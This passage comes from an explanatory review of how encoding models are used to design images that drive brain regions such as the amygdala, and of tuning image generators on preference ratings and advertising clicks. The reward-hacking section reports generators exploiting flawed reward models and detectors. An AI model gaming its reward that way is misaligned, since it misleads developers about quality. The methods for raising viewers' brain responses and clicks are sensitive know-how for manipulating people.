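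They report individual results for two people. In both, four of the five regions responded most to the images designed for them. The difference was significant for the FFA, EBA and retrosplenial complex in one person and only for the FFA in the other. They also based images on an average of four people and showed them to four others. These images had a significant effect in V3, the FFA and the EBA. The experiment compared each region's images only with those designed for the other four regions, so it did not measure any gain over natural images. It does show that the images were somewhat selective, which a high response alone would not show.

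### The amygdala

The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe and receives much of its visual input from the ventral stream. Its role in emotion makes it a more worrying target for designed images than a region that responds to faces or places, though it is also harder to model.

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, built encoding models from the scans of 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. The models used features from a network trained to sort scenes into 20 emotional categories. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.046 in the amygdala, compared with 0.217 in early visual cortex. The amygdala figure corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation in the signal, without correcting for noise.

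They then synthesised images for the whole amygdala and for four of its parts. For three of the parts, the model responded more to images made for that part than to the other images, and a classifier could usually identify an image's target. But nobody viewed these images in a scanner, and the models are too weak to establish whether the images would affect a real amygdala at all.

Chen and colleagues used NeuroVolve to optimise 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response near zero. They made one version of each to raise the predicted response and another to lower it, using the average of eight people's models. The images meant to raise activity mostly showed people with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles. Those meant to lower it showed buildings, vehicles and other structures without people.

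Six new people saw these two sets along with three sets of photographs, chosen for high, low and near-zero predicted responses. Each of the 325 pictures appeared twice. The generated "high" images produced significantly more amygdala activity than the near-zero photographs they came from (p < 0.001), but not significantly more than the "high" photographs (p = 0.87). The generated "low" images did not reduce activity significantly (p = 0.09), although the "low" photographs did (p = 0.002).

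The experiment shows that a designed image can raise activity in the amygdala of someone whose brain data the model was not trained on. But it did not measure emotion. Viewers were asked to press a button when a picture repeated, and they may have felt nothing unusual. Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, studied people's emotional reactions to synthesised pictures, but those pictures were designed to maximise the activity of units in an artificial network, not of a brain region.

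### Designing for one person

People's brains respond differently to the same picture. In the 2023 experiment, the correlation between two people's responses in the target regions ranged from 0 to 0.35, though noise accounts for part of the difference. An image designed for one person might therefore work better than one designed for an average brain.

Gu and colleagues tested this in a second session with the same six people. They used each person's responses from the first session to adjust the weights on the eight existing models, then designed new images for that person's first fusiform face area. Adjusting the weights took about 2% as many responses as building a model from scratch. The table shows how much more each face region responded to a person's own synthetic images, in normalised units. An asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

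| Face region, from earlier to later in processing | Compared with images for the average brain | Compared with other people's images |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| First fusiform face area (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Second fusiform face area | 0.08 | 0.11* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.21* | 0.18* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | 0.13* |

Personalisation made no significant difference in the target region but helped in later face regions, perhaps because people differ more in how they recognise faces than in how they process the basic layout of a face. That explanation came after the results, and a test for a steady increase in the benefit from earlier to later regions was not significant (p of about 0.10). Choosing photographs for each person brought no benefit in any of the five regions.

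NeuroVolve's predictions suggest larger individual differences. For each of the eight people in the dataset, Chen and colleagues optimised images from the same 1,000 starting photographs and kept the best 50 for each region. In all six regions they studied, one person's images resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. For the FFA, two people's images tended to show young children, while another's showed groups of adults. People whose best photographs were alike tended to have similar generated images, with a correlation of 0.80 for the FFA but 0.40 over all six regions. Chen and colleagues have not tested these personal images in a scanner, and their amygdala experiment used the average brain.

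So far, the measured gains from tailoring images to individuals are small and inconsistent, while images designed for an average brain have repeatedly worked on new people. Someone who wanted to activate the FFA in many viewers would gain little from scanning each of them first.

### Does the region respond to what the picture shows?

*Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) ran BrainDiVE with a newer encoding model and again obtained the categories that earlier research had reported for each region. Such results confirm that the method works, but they are weak evidence of a new kind of control, because a researcher could get a similar response by choosing a good photograph, such as one filled with faces for a face region.

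The pictures can also mislead when the preference isn't already known. If a region responds strongly to surfing, the cause might be the water, the person or the pose. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduced BrainTRACE, a method for checking this. For each concept, it generates pictures that contain the concept and pictures of related things, such as a beach or a man fishing. It also makes counterfactual images, edited copies that remove the concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. An encoding model then predicts the region's response to each picture.

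A voxel's specificity score is the average of two margins. The first is its mean response to the concept minus its response to the ten related images that excite it most. The second is its response to each original image minus its response to the edited copy that excites it most. If a voxel's response is 2.0 to surfing, 1.9 to the strongest related images and 2.1 to the strongest edited copies, its margins are 0.1 and −0.1. Its specificity is therefore zero, however strongly it responds to surfing.

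Golbari and colleagues applied the test to 260 concepts. When they located each concept by response strength alone, 73% of the regions failed and 27% passed. When they used specificity to choose the voxels and withheld doubtful cases, 23% of the 260 concepts failed and 39% passed. More than a third of the regions they reported therefore still failed on new images.

The next table compares each method on its 50 best concepts, averaged over four people. Larger margins mean the voxels respond more specifically to the concept.

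| How the researchers chose the voxels | Measured response to the concept | Measured margin over related images | Predicted margin over edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response to generated pictures | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Strongest response to matching photographs | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The same, after checking that the photographs show the concept | 1.12 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Response and specificity together | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

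The 73% failure rate depends partly on how strict the test is. A region can respond more to surfing than to most beach scenes and still fail because of the ten that excite it most. The rate is also based on predicted responses, whereas in the measured data even the methods based on strength alone kept a positive average margin. The check also depends on the quality of its edits, since an image editor may leave traces of the concept or change something else.

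For bodies and words, 99% of the 100 most specific voxels lay inside the regions that earlier research had identified, compared with 90% for faces and 74% for places. Interpreting images optimised for the FFA is therefore fairly safe, but it is much less safe for a region such as the amygdala, where the optimised images combined faces, smiles, visible teeth and close-up views. None of the scanner experiments tested which of these features mattered by showing people edited copies of an optimised image.

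Someone who only wants a strong response may not care what causes it, but would care if the image also changed activity in other regions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, activity in 63 of 378 brain regions changed significantly in the same direction for the generated "high" images and the "high" photographs. The generated images also produced more activity in V4 than the matching photographs, whether the images were meant to raise or lower the amygdala's response, possibly because the generated images had bright colours and textures.

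To produce more selective effects, Gifford and Cichy (2024), in *Disentangling the unique contribution of human retinotopic regions using neural control*, screened more than 100,000 photographs for ones predicted to activate one early visual region while suppressing another. The predicted separation held across people and was clearest for regions that are not next to each other. Viewers' EEG responses also differed between the two kinds of photograph chosen to separate V1 from V4.

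## Why a model that predicts neurons well may fail to control them, 2025 to 2026

Researchers usually judge an encoding model by how well it predicts responses to held-out photographs. Many very different models now do about equally well on this test. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared a range of networks on public recordings from monkey visual cortex, and their scores had a standard deviation below 0.03, although networks built to imitate known properties of V1 did significantly better in that area. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that hundreds of models have scores within 0.1 of each other for high-level visual cortex.

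Prince, Wang and their colleagues at Harvard designed images with different models, showed them to monkeys, and found that the choice of model mattered a great deal. This suggests that the models had not all captured the same properties of the neurons.

### Changing one photograph in eleven steps

The first experiment compared two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, one with ordinary training and one with robust training. The researchers recorded from face-selective patches of IT in two monkeys and fitted both models to the responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well.

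The researchers then used feature accentuation, which starts from a real photograph and follows the model's gradient to strengthen or weaken the features the model uses to predict a site's response. The aim is to reach a chosen predicted response, not the highest possible one. The method uses no generative prior, so the changes depend only on the photograph and the encoding model.

For each of the five most reliable sites in a monkey, the researchers took ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, so that the predicted responses rose in regular steps from below the response to the original to above it. The monkey saw these images the next day. If a model had captured what drives the site, firing should have risen from one version to the next. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and the measured responses.

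| Model that guided the changes | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with robust training | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The ordinary model had some control over the neurons, but much less than the robust model. Its changes to the images mostly affected local texture, such as hair and fur, whereas the robust model's changes emphasised the contours of faces.

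The researchers also made controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains the idea with handwritten digits. If people and models all read ordinary digits correctly, the results don't show which model works most like a person. Researchers can learn more from a shape that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, because people's answers will match one model more often than the other.

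For each controversial image in the monkey experiment, one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025) reports that images that the ordinary model rated high and the robust model rated low reduced firing, and images with the opposite ratings increased it. The two models probably shared the features that predict responses to photographs, while the features found only in the ordinary model were largely spurious.

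### Ten networks in five monkeys

Ten sites in face patches are a narrow basis for general conclusions, so the team ran a larger comparison, which Wang (2025) describes in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. Five macaques saw about 1,000 photographs while the researchers recorded from V3, V4 or the front part of IT. Overnight, they used ridge regression to fit encoding models based on ten pretrained networks, and chose the layer that best predicted each site. The networks included the older AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, and some were robustly trained.

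For the most reliable sites, each model again produced 11 versions of each of ten photographs, making 1,100 images per site across all ten models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), a post by the researchers about the full study, adds that some of the 11 target levels were far beyond the neurons' normal range of responses.

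Most models other than AlexNet were about equally accurate on held-out photographs, but the images they produced differed greatly. Images from the robust ResNet and the robust vision transformer consistently changed firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These two networks process images in very different ways, so their success is probably due more to their training than to their design.

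Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, summarise the comparison in three findings:

- Accurate prediction did not ensure control.
- Models that failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency detail, which had less effect on the neurons.
- Some models that failed to produce effective images could still predict which images from other models would work.

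The last finding is puzzling, because a search for effective images would seem to need only a model that can recognise them.

### Prediction and control depend on different errors

Wang and colleagues explain these findings with a simplified linear model. Suppose an image has a list of features $z$, measured relative to their averages, and a neuron's response is $w \cdot z$. The researchers don't know the true weights $w$, so they use recordings to estimate fitted weights $\hat{w}$.

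For a photograph, the error in the prediction is $(\hat{w} - w) \cdot z$. If the features vary independently and feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ across photographs, the average squared error is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \, (\hat{w}_i - w_i)^2$$

A wrong weight therefore adds little to the error if its feature hardly varies among photographs.

Designing an image is different. The search moves the features in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, which is the direction of the fitted weights themselves. For a step of length 1,

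$$\text{predicted rise} = \lVert \hat{w} \rVert, \qquad \text{real rise} = \frac{w \cdot \hat{w}}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert}$$

Neither expression contains the variances $\lambda_i$, so a wrong weight has its full effect on the designed image even if the feature varies little in photographs.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are two features, contour shape with a variance of 100 and fine texture with a variance of 0.01. The neuron responds only to the contour, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the fitted weights are (1, 3).

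On photographs, the average squared error is

$$100 \times 0^2 + 0.01 \times 3^2 = 0.09$$

The variance of the neuron's response is 100, so the model explains $1 - 0.09/100$, or about 99.9%, of it, which is almost perfect by the usual test.

Now take a step of length 1 along the fitted weights. The model predicts a rise of $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$. The real rise is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

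or a tenth of the prediction. Most of the step went into the texture, which moved by 0.95. That is more than nine times its standard deviation of 0.1, so the new image has far more of this texture than any ordinary photograph. The contour, which the neuron responds to, moved by only 3% of its standard deviation.

The example also explains the third finding. Suppose a second model has fitted weights of (1, −3). It is just as accurate on photographs, and its predictions for them have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the first model's. The table shows each model's predictions for a step of length 1 in different directions.

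| Direction of the step | Neuron's real change | First model's prediction | Second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first model's weights | 0.32 | 3.16 | −2.53 |
| Along the second model's weights | 0.32 | −2.53 | 3.16 |
| Along the true weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, both flawed models correctly predict the effect of an image made using a better model. That image doesn't change the texture, so their incorrect texture weight doesn't affect the prediction. The models fail only when their own weights guide the search, because the search then exploits the error by changing the texture.

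The small actual rise in firing also helps to explain the low correlations in the monkeys. Suppose that 11 images are meant to raise a neuron's firing in steps of one unit, and that noise in the measured responses has a standard deviation of one unit. If firing rises by the full intended amount, the correlation between intended and measured responses will be about 0.95. If it rises by only a tenth of that amount, the correlation will be about 0.30, because most of the variation in the measured responses will be noise.

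Without noise, both correlations would be 1, because a correlation depends on whether firing rises in step with the targets, not on how far it rises. The Harvard correlations are therefore evidence that the robust models' images reliably moved firing in the intended direction, but not that firing reached the intended levels. Whether it did would matter most for targets far outside the natural range.

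### Where the wrong weights come from

The error in the example is of a realistic size. In ordinary regression with independent features, the typical error in a fitted weight is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N \lambda_i}}$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the responses. Suppose that there are 1,000 photographs and that the noise variance is 90, nearly as large as the variance of the neuron's real response. The typical error is then 0.03 for the contour weight and 3 for the texture weight. The photographs contain so little variation in the texture that they can't establish how the neuron responds to it.

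Ridge regression would shrink an isolated error like this one. But encoding models often have thousands of features, and many small errors can add up. If 10,000 features that hardly vary each have a weight that is wrong by only 0.03, the combined error has a length of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.03 = 3$$

This would harm control as much as the single large error did, but would barely reduce prediction accuracy. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes the statistics of large tables of noisy numbers, to predict which combinations of features are most prone to error. The prediction depends on the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the neuron's responses.

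In natural images, fine detail varies much less than broad patterns do. Errors therefore tend to accumulate in the weights for fine detail, which would explain why the unsuccessful models added so much of it. Robust training probably helps because it makes a network less sensitive to faint changes in pixels, so the regression has fewer fragile features to use. But Wang and colleagues don't test this link directly in their summary, and the theory treats the response as a fixed weighted sum, while the features in a real network change in complicated ways as the pixels change.

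The theory implies that designed images should stay closer to natural ones. This can be done by multiplying each fitted weight by the variance of its feature before taking the step. In the example, this changes the direction from (1, 3) to (100, 0.03), which is almost exactly the true direction. A generative prior has a similar purpose. Either approach could miss an effective image if the neuron responds strongly to something that rarely occurs in photographs. The theory assumes this is uncommon and that most of what a neuron responds to varies among natural images.

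Another safeguard is to rank the finished images with a second model, as Chen and colleagues did in NeuroVolve. In the example, this check would reject the first model's images, because the second model predicts a fall of 2.53 instead of a rise. The check would fail if both models had the same wrong weight. Reward models, which predict human ratings, can cause a similar problem when a generator optimises too hard against them.

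### Small changes in models of the human brain

In September 2025, McNeal and Ratan Murty reported a similar pattern in models of the human face, body and place areas. The models were equally accurate but differed greatly in their sensitivity to small edits to an image. McNeal and Ratan Murty asked whether a linear readout removes the peculiarities of the network it is built on. Fitting the readout to brain data might favour features that the brain also uses, in which case equally accurate models should be much alike. It might instead favour any features that predict the recorded responses, including fragile ones that have nothing to do with the brain.

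McNeal and Ratan Murty built encoding models from 14 pretrained networks and from several versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of robust training. They computed nearly two million small image changes, each designed to raise or lower a model's prediction as far as possible within a perturbation budget. For most tests they used an $l_2$ budget of 5, which was below the level people noticed in a pilot experiment.

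All the ordinary models were highly sensitive even at a budget of 1, although BLIP2, which was trained on images and text together, was somewhat more stable. Fitting the models to brain data had evidently not removed the fragile features.

The test of whether edits transferred between models used a single step along each model's gradient, which is the direction a search for a stronger response would take first. The poor transfer between ordinary models therefore means that they implied different ways to control the same brain area. The two models in the example above are an extreme case, since they make similar predictions for photographs but differ on which way to change the texture.

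These results support Wang and colleagues' explanation, but they come only from models. The evidence that robust models are closer to the brain comes from the monkey recordings and holds for only some neurons.

### Images that make robust models disagree

The success of robust models might suggest that they respond to images much as primates do. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli for four robust networks that classify photographs, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. All four had been trained to withstand changes of up to 4 levels per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale.

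In earlier experiments with controversial stimuli, published in 2020, Golan and colleagues adjusted the pixels of small images directly. When they optimised images to make two robust models disagree, people often could not recognise the results. A model that confidently names an object in such an image is clearly wrong, but these images are little help in finding where people place the boundary between two real categories.

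Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN as a generative prior. For each image, they gave two networks different target categories, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched for the generator input $h$ that minimised

$$-\log P_1(A \mid G(h)) - \log P_2(B \mid G(h))$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two networks' probabilities, $A$ and $B$ are their target categories, and $G$ is the generator. The score is low only if each network is confident in its own target. The search used a gradient-free algorithm that tried 22 candidates in each round for up to 500 rounds.

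With eight categories, there are 56 ways to assign two different targets to a pair of networks. The four networks form six pairs, and the researchers kept three images for each combination:

$$6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$$

Sixty people recruited online passed the quality checks. Each judged 168 images without a time limit, choosing between the two target categories and reporting how certain they were. Ten people judged each image.

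| Whose answers were compared with each person's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two networks used to make the image | 48.6% to 51.3%, depending on the network |
| The other two networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The first row compares each network with people's choices only on images designed to make that network disagree with another. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted each person's choice well, so people were not just guessing. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%.

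In the first row, the average over the four networks has to be about 50%, whatever people choose. Each image sets two networks against each other, and the person has only two options, so anyone who agrees with one network must disagree with the other. The row does show that no network did clearly better than its rivals. One could have done so, because when the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

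The 17 other networks provide a fairer measure of the gap between networks and people, because nobody had designed the images to expose their errors. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Those that resisted adversarial perturbations better did not match people significantly better.

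### How both findings can hold

The Harvard experiments mainly compared robust models with ordinary ones, while Reznik and colleagues compared robust models with people. A robust model can be much better than an ordinary one and still differ considerably from a person. In 2020, when Golan and colleagues set a robust model against an ordinary one, people also tended to agree with the robust model.

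Deliberately searching for disagreements also makes a model look worse than it would on randomly chosen images. Suppose that two models each match people on 90% of images with two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

or 18% of the images. On those, each model matches people exactly half the time. A score of 50% on controversial stimuli is therefore compatible with good agreement elsewhere.

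Robust training also aims only to keep a network's answer stable when the pixels of a training photograph change slightly. It doesn't determine where the boundaries between categories should lie among images far from those photographs. Some of the BigGAN images were far from the training photographs. People still classified them consistently, but the networks had never learned how to classify them.

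Control requires something different of a model, which must predict which changes to the current picture will increase a neuron's firing. A search using the model can succeed even if the model doesn't divide lions from dogs exactly where people do. The same applies to the edits by Gaziv and colleagues that led most people to report a chosen animal. Such edits can move a picture well into the new category, so a small error in the model's boundary may not matter.

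The Harvard team also fitted new weights to each neuron's responses, whereas Reznik and colleagues used the networks' own category labels. A network may contain features that the brain uses but combine them differently when it classifies an object. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) provides some evidence for this, using recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

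For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues found the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separated the two. This sum scored each picture by how car-like or boat-like the neural response to it was. They did the same with each network's features, then correlated the scores of different monkeys and networks within each category. A high correlation means that the same pictures are typical or ambiguous examples for both.

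The noise-corrected correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ordinary networks. Robust training made the networks much more like one another but did not raise their correlation with the monkeys. Networks that were more accurate at naming photographs tended to match the monkeys less closely. The data come from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons each, but they suggest that robust networks can share useful features with the visual cortex without using them in the same way to tell objects apart.

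Image designers can therefore rely on a robust network more for predicting which changes will affect a viewer than for predicting what the viewer will say the changed image shows. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained for one kind of perturbation budget, so other kinds of robust training might match people better. They also suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each category look like instead of only learning to tell categories apart. In the 2020 experiments, these classifiers predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative ones, but the images were small and simple.

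The comparison with people is also uneven because the search targeted the weaknesses of particular networks, but nobody searched for the weaknesses of particular people. An individual might have unusual responses that no ordinary experiment would reveal. Wei and colleagues' digits, designed to make pairs of viewers disagree, were a small step towards such a test, but finding one person's weaknesses among realistic pictures would require far more responses from that person.

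## Image generators trained on ratings, clicks and predicted brain responses, 2023 to 2026

XDream, BrainDiVE and NeuroVolve search for one image at a time and leave the image generator unchanged. Developers can also retrain the generator so that its images tend to score higher. Since 2023 they have done this with scores learned from people's ratings, and online retailers have since done it with clicks. Predicted brain responses are a possible third signal. Researchers have used them to guide searches for single images and videos, and in 2026 tested whether they track which moments viewers replay.

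### Learning from people's choices

Training a generator takes far more pictures than people could rate one by one, so developers first train a reward model. They show people two images made from the same text prompt, ask which is better, and fit a network that gives each image a score $r$. The fitting makes the difference between two scores predict the choice:

$$P(\text{people choose A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

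When two images have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to about 5 million choices that visitors to the Arena website had made between images from more than 100 generators.

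The next step is to tune the generator so that its images score higher. A generator tuned on the score alone may lose abilities it had before. *DPOK* (2023), an early method, therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original generator:

$$\max_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

For a given prompt, $p_\theta$ is the probability of each image under the tuned generator and $p_{\text{pre}}$ is its probability under the original one. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the reward against the penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\text{pre}})$ over the tuned generator's images. It is zero if tuning has not changed the probabilities, and it grows as the tuned generator produces more images that were rare under the original.

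Suppose that for one prompt the original generator draws an empty landscape 90% of the time and adds a person 10% of the time. The reward model scores the version with a person 1 point higher. The best solution multiplies each version's original share by $e^{\alpha r / \beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With $\alpha = 1$, this gives:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of pictures with a person |
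|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

When the empty landscape scores 1 point lower than the alternative, people still choose it 27% of the time. Without a penalty, the tuned generator would never draw it, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety in a real generator trained on PickScore, a public reward model built from people's choices. Without the penalty, image quality held up but variety collapsed. On two other tasks, arranging objects and rendering text, removing the penalty lowered image quality.

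### Rising scores and worse pictures

A different problem arises when the reward model is wrong. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including features that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. A similar failure occurs with encoding models that predict neurons' responses well but control them poorly. In both cases, optimisation produces images for which the model's predictions are wrong.

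In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator tuned on the reward model HPSv3 added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the image still scored highly. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator rewarded for how well software could read the text in its images. It reached the maximum score with text that dominated the image and crowded out its details. As the reward rose, a separate AI model rated the images lower for general quality. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that another reward model's scores kept rising after the images had become severely over-saturated.

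The direction of the drift varies between reward models. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports unrequested people and a shift towards anime. Ban and colleagues saw garbled text and a shift towards photographic realism, even when the prompt named a storybook illustrator's style.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned a generator only on CLIP, a score that measures how well an image matches its prompt, while tracking CLIP and three other scores. They also checked how often each score favours the image that people choose.

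| Score | Agreement with people's choices | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the training target) | 60% | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 88% | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 73% | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88% | −0.05% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, CLIP scores rose with almost no loss in the other scores. After that, HPS and HP fell, and both predict people's choices better than CLIP does. But there was a rise in ICT, which also reflects how well the picture matches the prompt, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that people would like the later pictures less.

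Studies with human judges give more direct evidence. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), two training methods raised PickScore by similar amounts, from 21.70 to 22.82 and 22.78, but people rated one method's images higher for quality in 70% of comparisons. For *HPSv3++* (2026), researchers tuned two copies of a generator in the same way, one on an older reward model and the other on a newer one. Twelve people compared the results for 100 prompts and chose images from the copy tuned on the newer model 77.5% of the time.

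Even millions of votes don't remove the problem. When Ban and colleagues tuned the generator Ideogram-4 on their reward model and a score for rendering text correctly, two AI judges preferred the tuned version to the original in only 27% and 29% of comparisons. For another generator, FLUX.2-dev, which they tuned on the reward model alone, the same judges preferred the tuned version in 51% and 42%. These were the best results from five points in training, so stopping earlier or later would not have helped much.

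To fix this, the researchers added other scores. During training, an AI model checked each image against a list of yes-or-no questions about the prompt, 18 on average. If the prompt was strict, it also checked for unrequested additions. Detectors looked for garbled text and unwanted realism. When a detector found a fault, the researchers cancelled any positive preference score for that image, but they gave no credit for avoiding the fault. They also tried rewarding images for passing the detectors. That version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original in 53% of comparisons, compared with 63% for the version with cancelled scores. It probably did worse because the model had learned to exploit the detectors too.

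Training the reward model on more votes improved the generator, with diminishing returns. The generator tuned with the combined scores won 54% of the AI judge's comparisons against the original generator when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000 and 64% with over 5 million.

In live votes by people, the combined method raised FLUX.2-dev's Arena rating from 1133 to 1202 and Ideogram-4's from 1204 to 1224. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose the tuned version over the original about 60% of the time for FLUX.2-dev and 53% for Ideogram-4. Training on ratings can therefore produce pictures that people prefer, but developers have to keep checking for cases where the score doesn't match people's preferences.

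### Advertising images trained on clicks

Online shops can record what customers click on without asking for their opinions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, used clicks to train a system that makes product advertisements. Many of the team worked at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A language model describes a background, and an image generator adds it around a photograph of the product. A reward model predicts which of two images will get the higher click rate. Training then makes the language model more likely to write the description that produced the predicted winner and less likely to write the other one.

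The reward model was trained on 1.15 million pairs of advertisements, but it picked the image with the higher click rate in 58.6% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Noise in the click data probably explains part of this low accuracy. Each test image had at least 1,000 views. At a click rate of 1.5%, 1,000 views bring about 15 clicks, give or take 4, so chance can easily reverse the order of two images with similar click rates. Training images needed only 50 views, which would bring less than one click on average at that rate.

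Although this predictor was weak, images from the system tuned with it had a click rate 7.4% higher than the untuned system's in a one-week test with more than 10 million views. This relative gain would raise a rate of 1.50% to about 1.61%. In a separate randomised comparison with over 60 million views, adding the new images raised the click rate by 2%.

Optimising for clicks alone made the advertisements less coherent. Advertising professionals judged that the background suited the product in 84% of images before training and in 60% after five rounds. A sporty background that attracts clicks for running shoes might end up behind a cosmetic. The researchers added a training term that favours a description only when it is paired with the product it was written for, and this kept the figure at 80%. Staff also removed mismatched images before the field test.

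In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JD.com data from 40 million users to make different images for different groups of customers. For each product, they sorted customers into at most five groups by attributes such as age and purchasing power. They then tested several methods for a week on 10,000 products.

| Method | Click rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned system | 1.46% | |
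| Tuned on clicks, without group information | 1.48% | +1.4% |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 1.51% | +3.4% |
| Tuned on clicks for each group | 1.54% | +5.5% |

Most of the gain came from tailoring the images to groups. The older method gained 3.4% in this test, less than half its gain in its own test, although the two tests used different untuned systems for comparison.

*Dynamic Product Image Generation and Recommendation at Scale for Personalized E-commerce* (2024) found that generated backgrounds increased clicks by about 15% over the original product images, while adjusting only the product's size and position increased them by about 5%. A shop can also use a model to choose among existing images. When the retailer Taobao tried this for a month with *Creative4U* (2025), click rates were 1.3% to 2.4% higher than with a comparison method that learned from past clicks.

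These effects on behaviour are real but small. At a click rate of 1.5%, a 5% improvement adds less than one click per 1,000 views.

### How many views a test needs

Suppose that one version of an image has a click rate of 2.0% and another has 2.2%. To tell them apart, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \, \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0215)}{0.002^2} \approx 80{,}700$$

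views. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two click rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.842 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

A platform with 10 million views a day could therefore test about 124 versions daily. Detecting a smaller difference, such as the one between 1.46% and 1.54% that Lu and colleagues reported, takes about 362,000 views per version, so the same platform could test only 27 versions a day.

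Testing many versions also produces false positives. If the platform compared 123 new versions with its current image and all performed equally well, about six would still differ significantly from it by chance, and about three of those would seem to perform better.

Comparing the two versions takes 161,400 views, and one person seeing 100 advertisements a day would need more than four years to supply them. A company that wants to personalise images by clicks therefore has to pool data from similar people, as Lu and colleagues did, or rely on a model. XDream could work from single responses because a neuron's spike count differs clearly between good and bad images, whereas one missing click carries almost no information.

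Some developers ask people whether they would click on an image, which is cheaper than collecting real clicks. In *DiffAuction* (2026), five people rated how willing they would be to click on each of 570 advertising images, and a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with their average ratings. But people may not click on what they say they would, and real clicks were much harder for JD.com's reward model to predict.

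### What TRIBE v2 predicts

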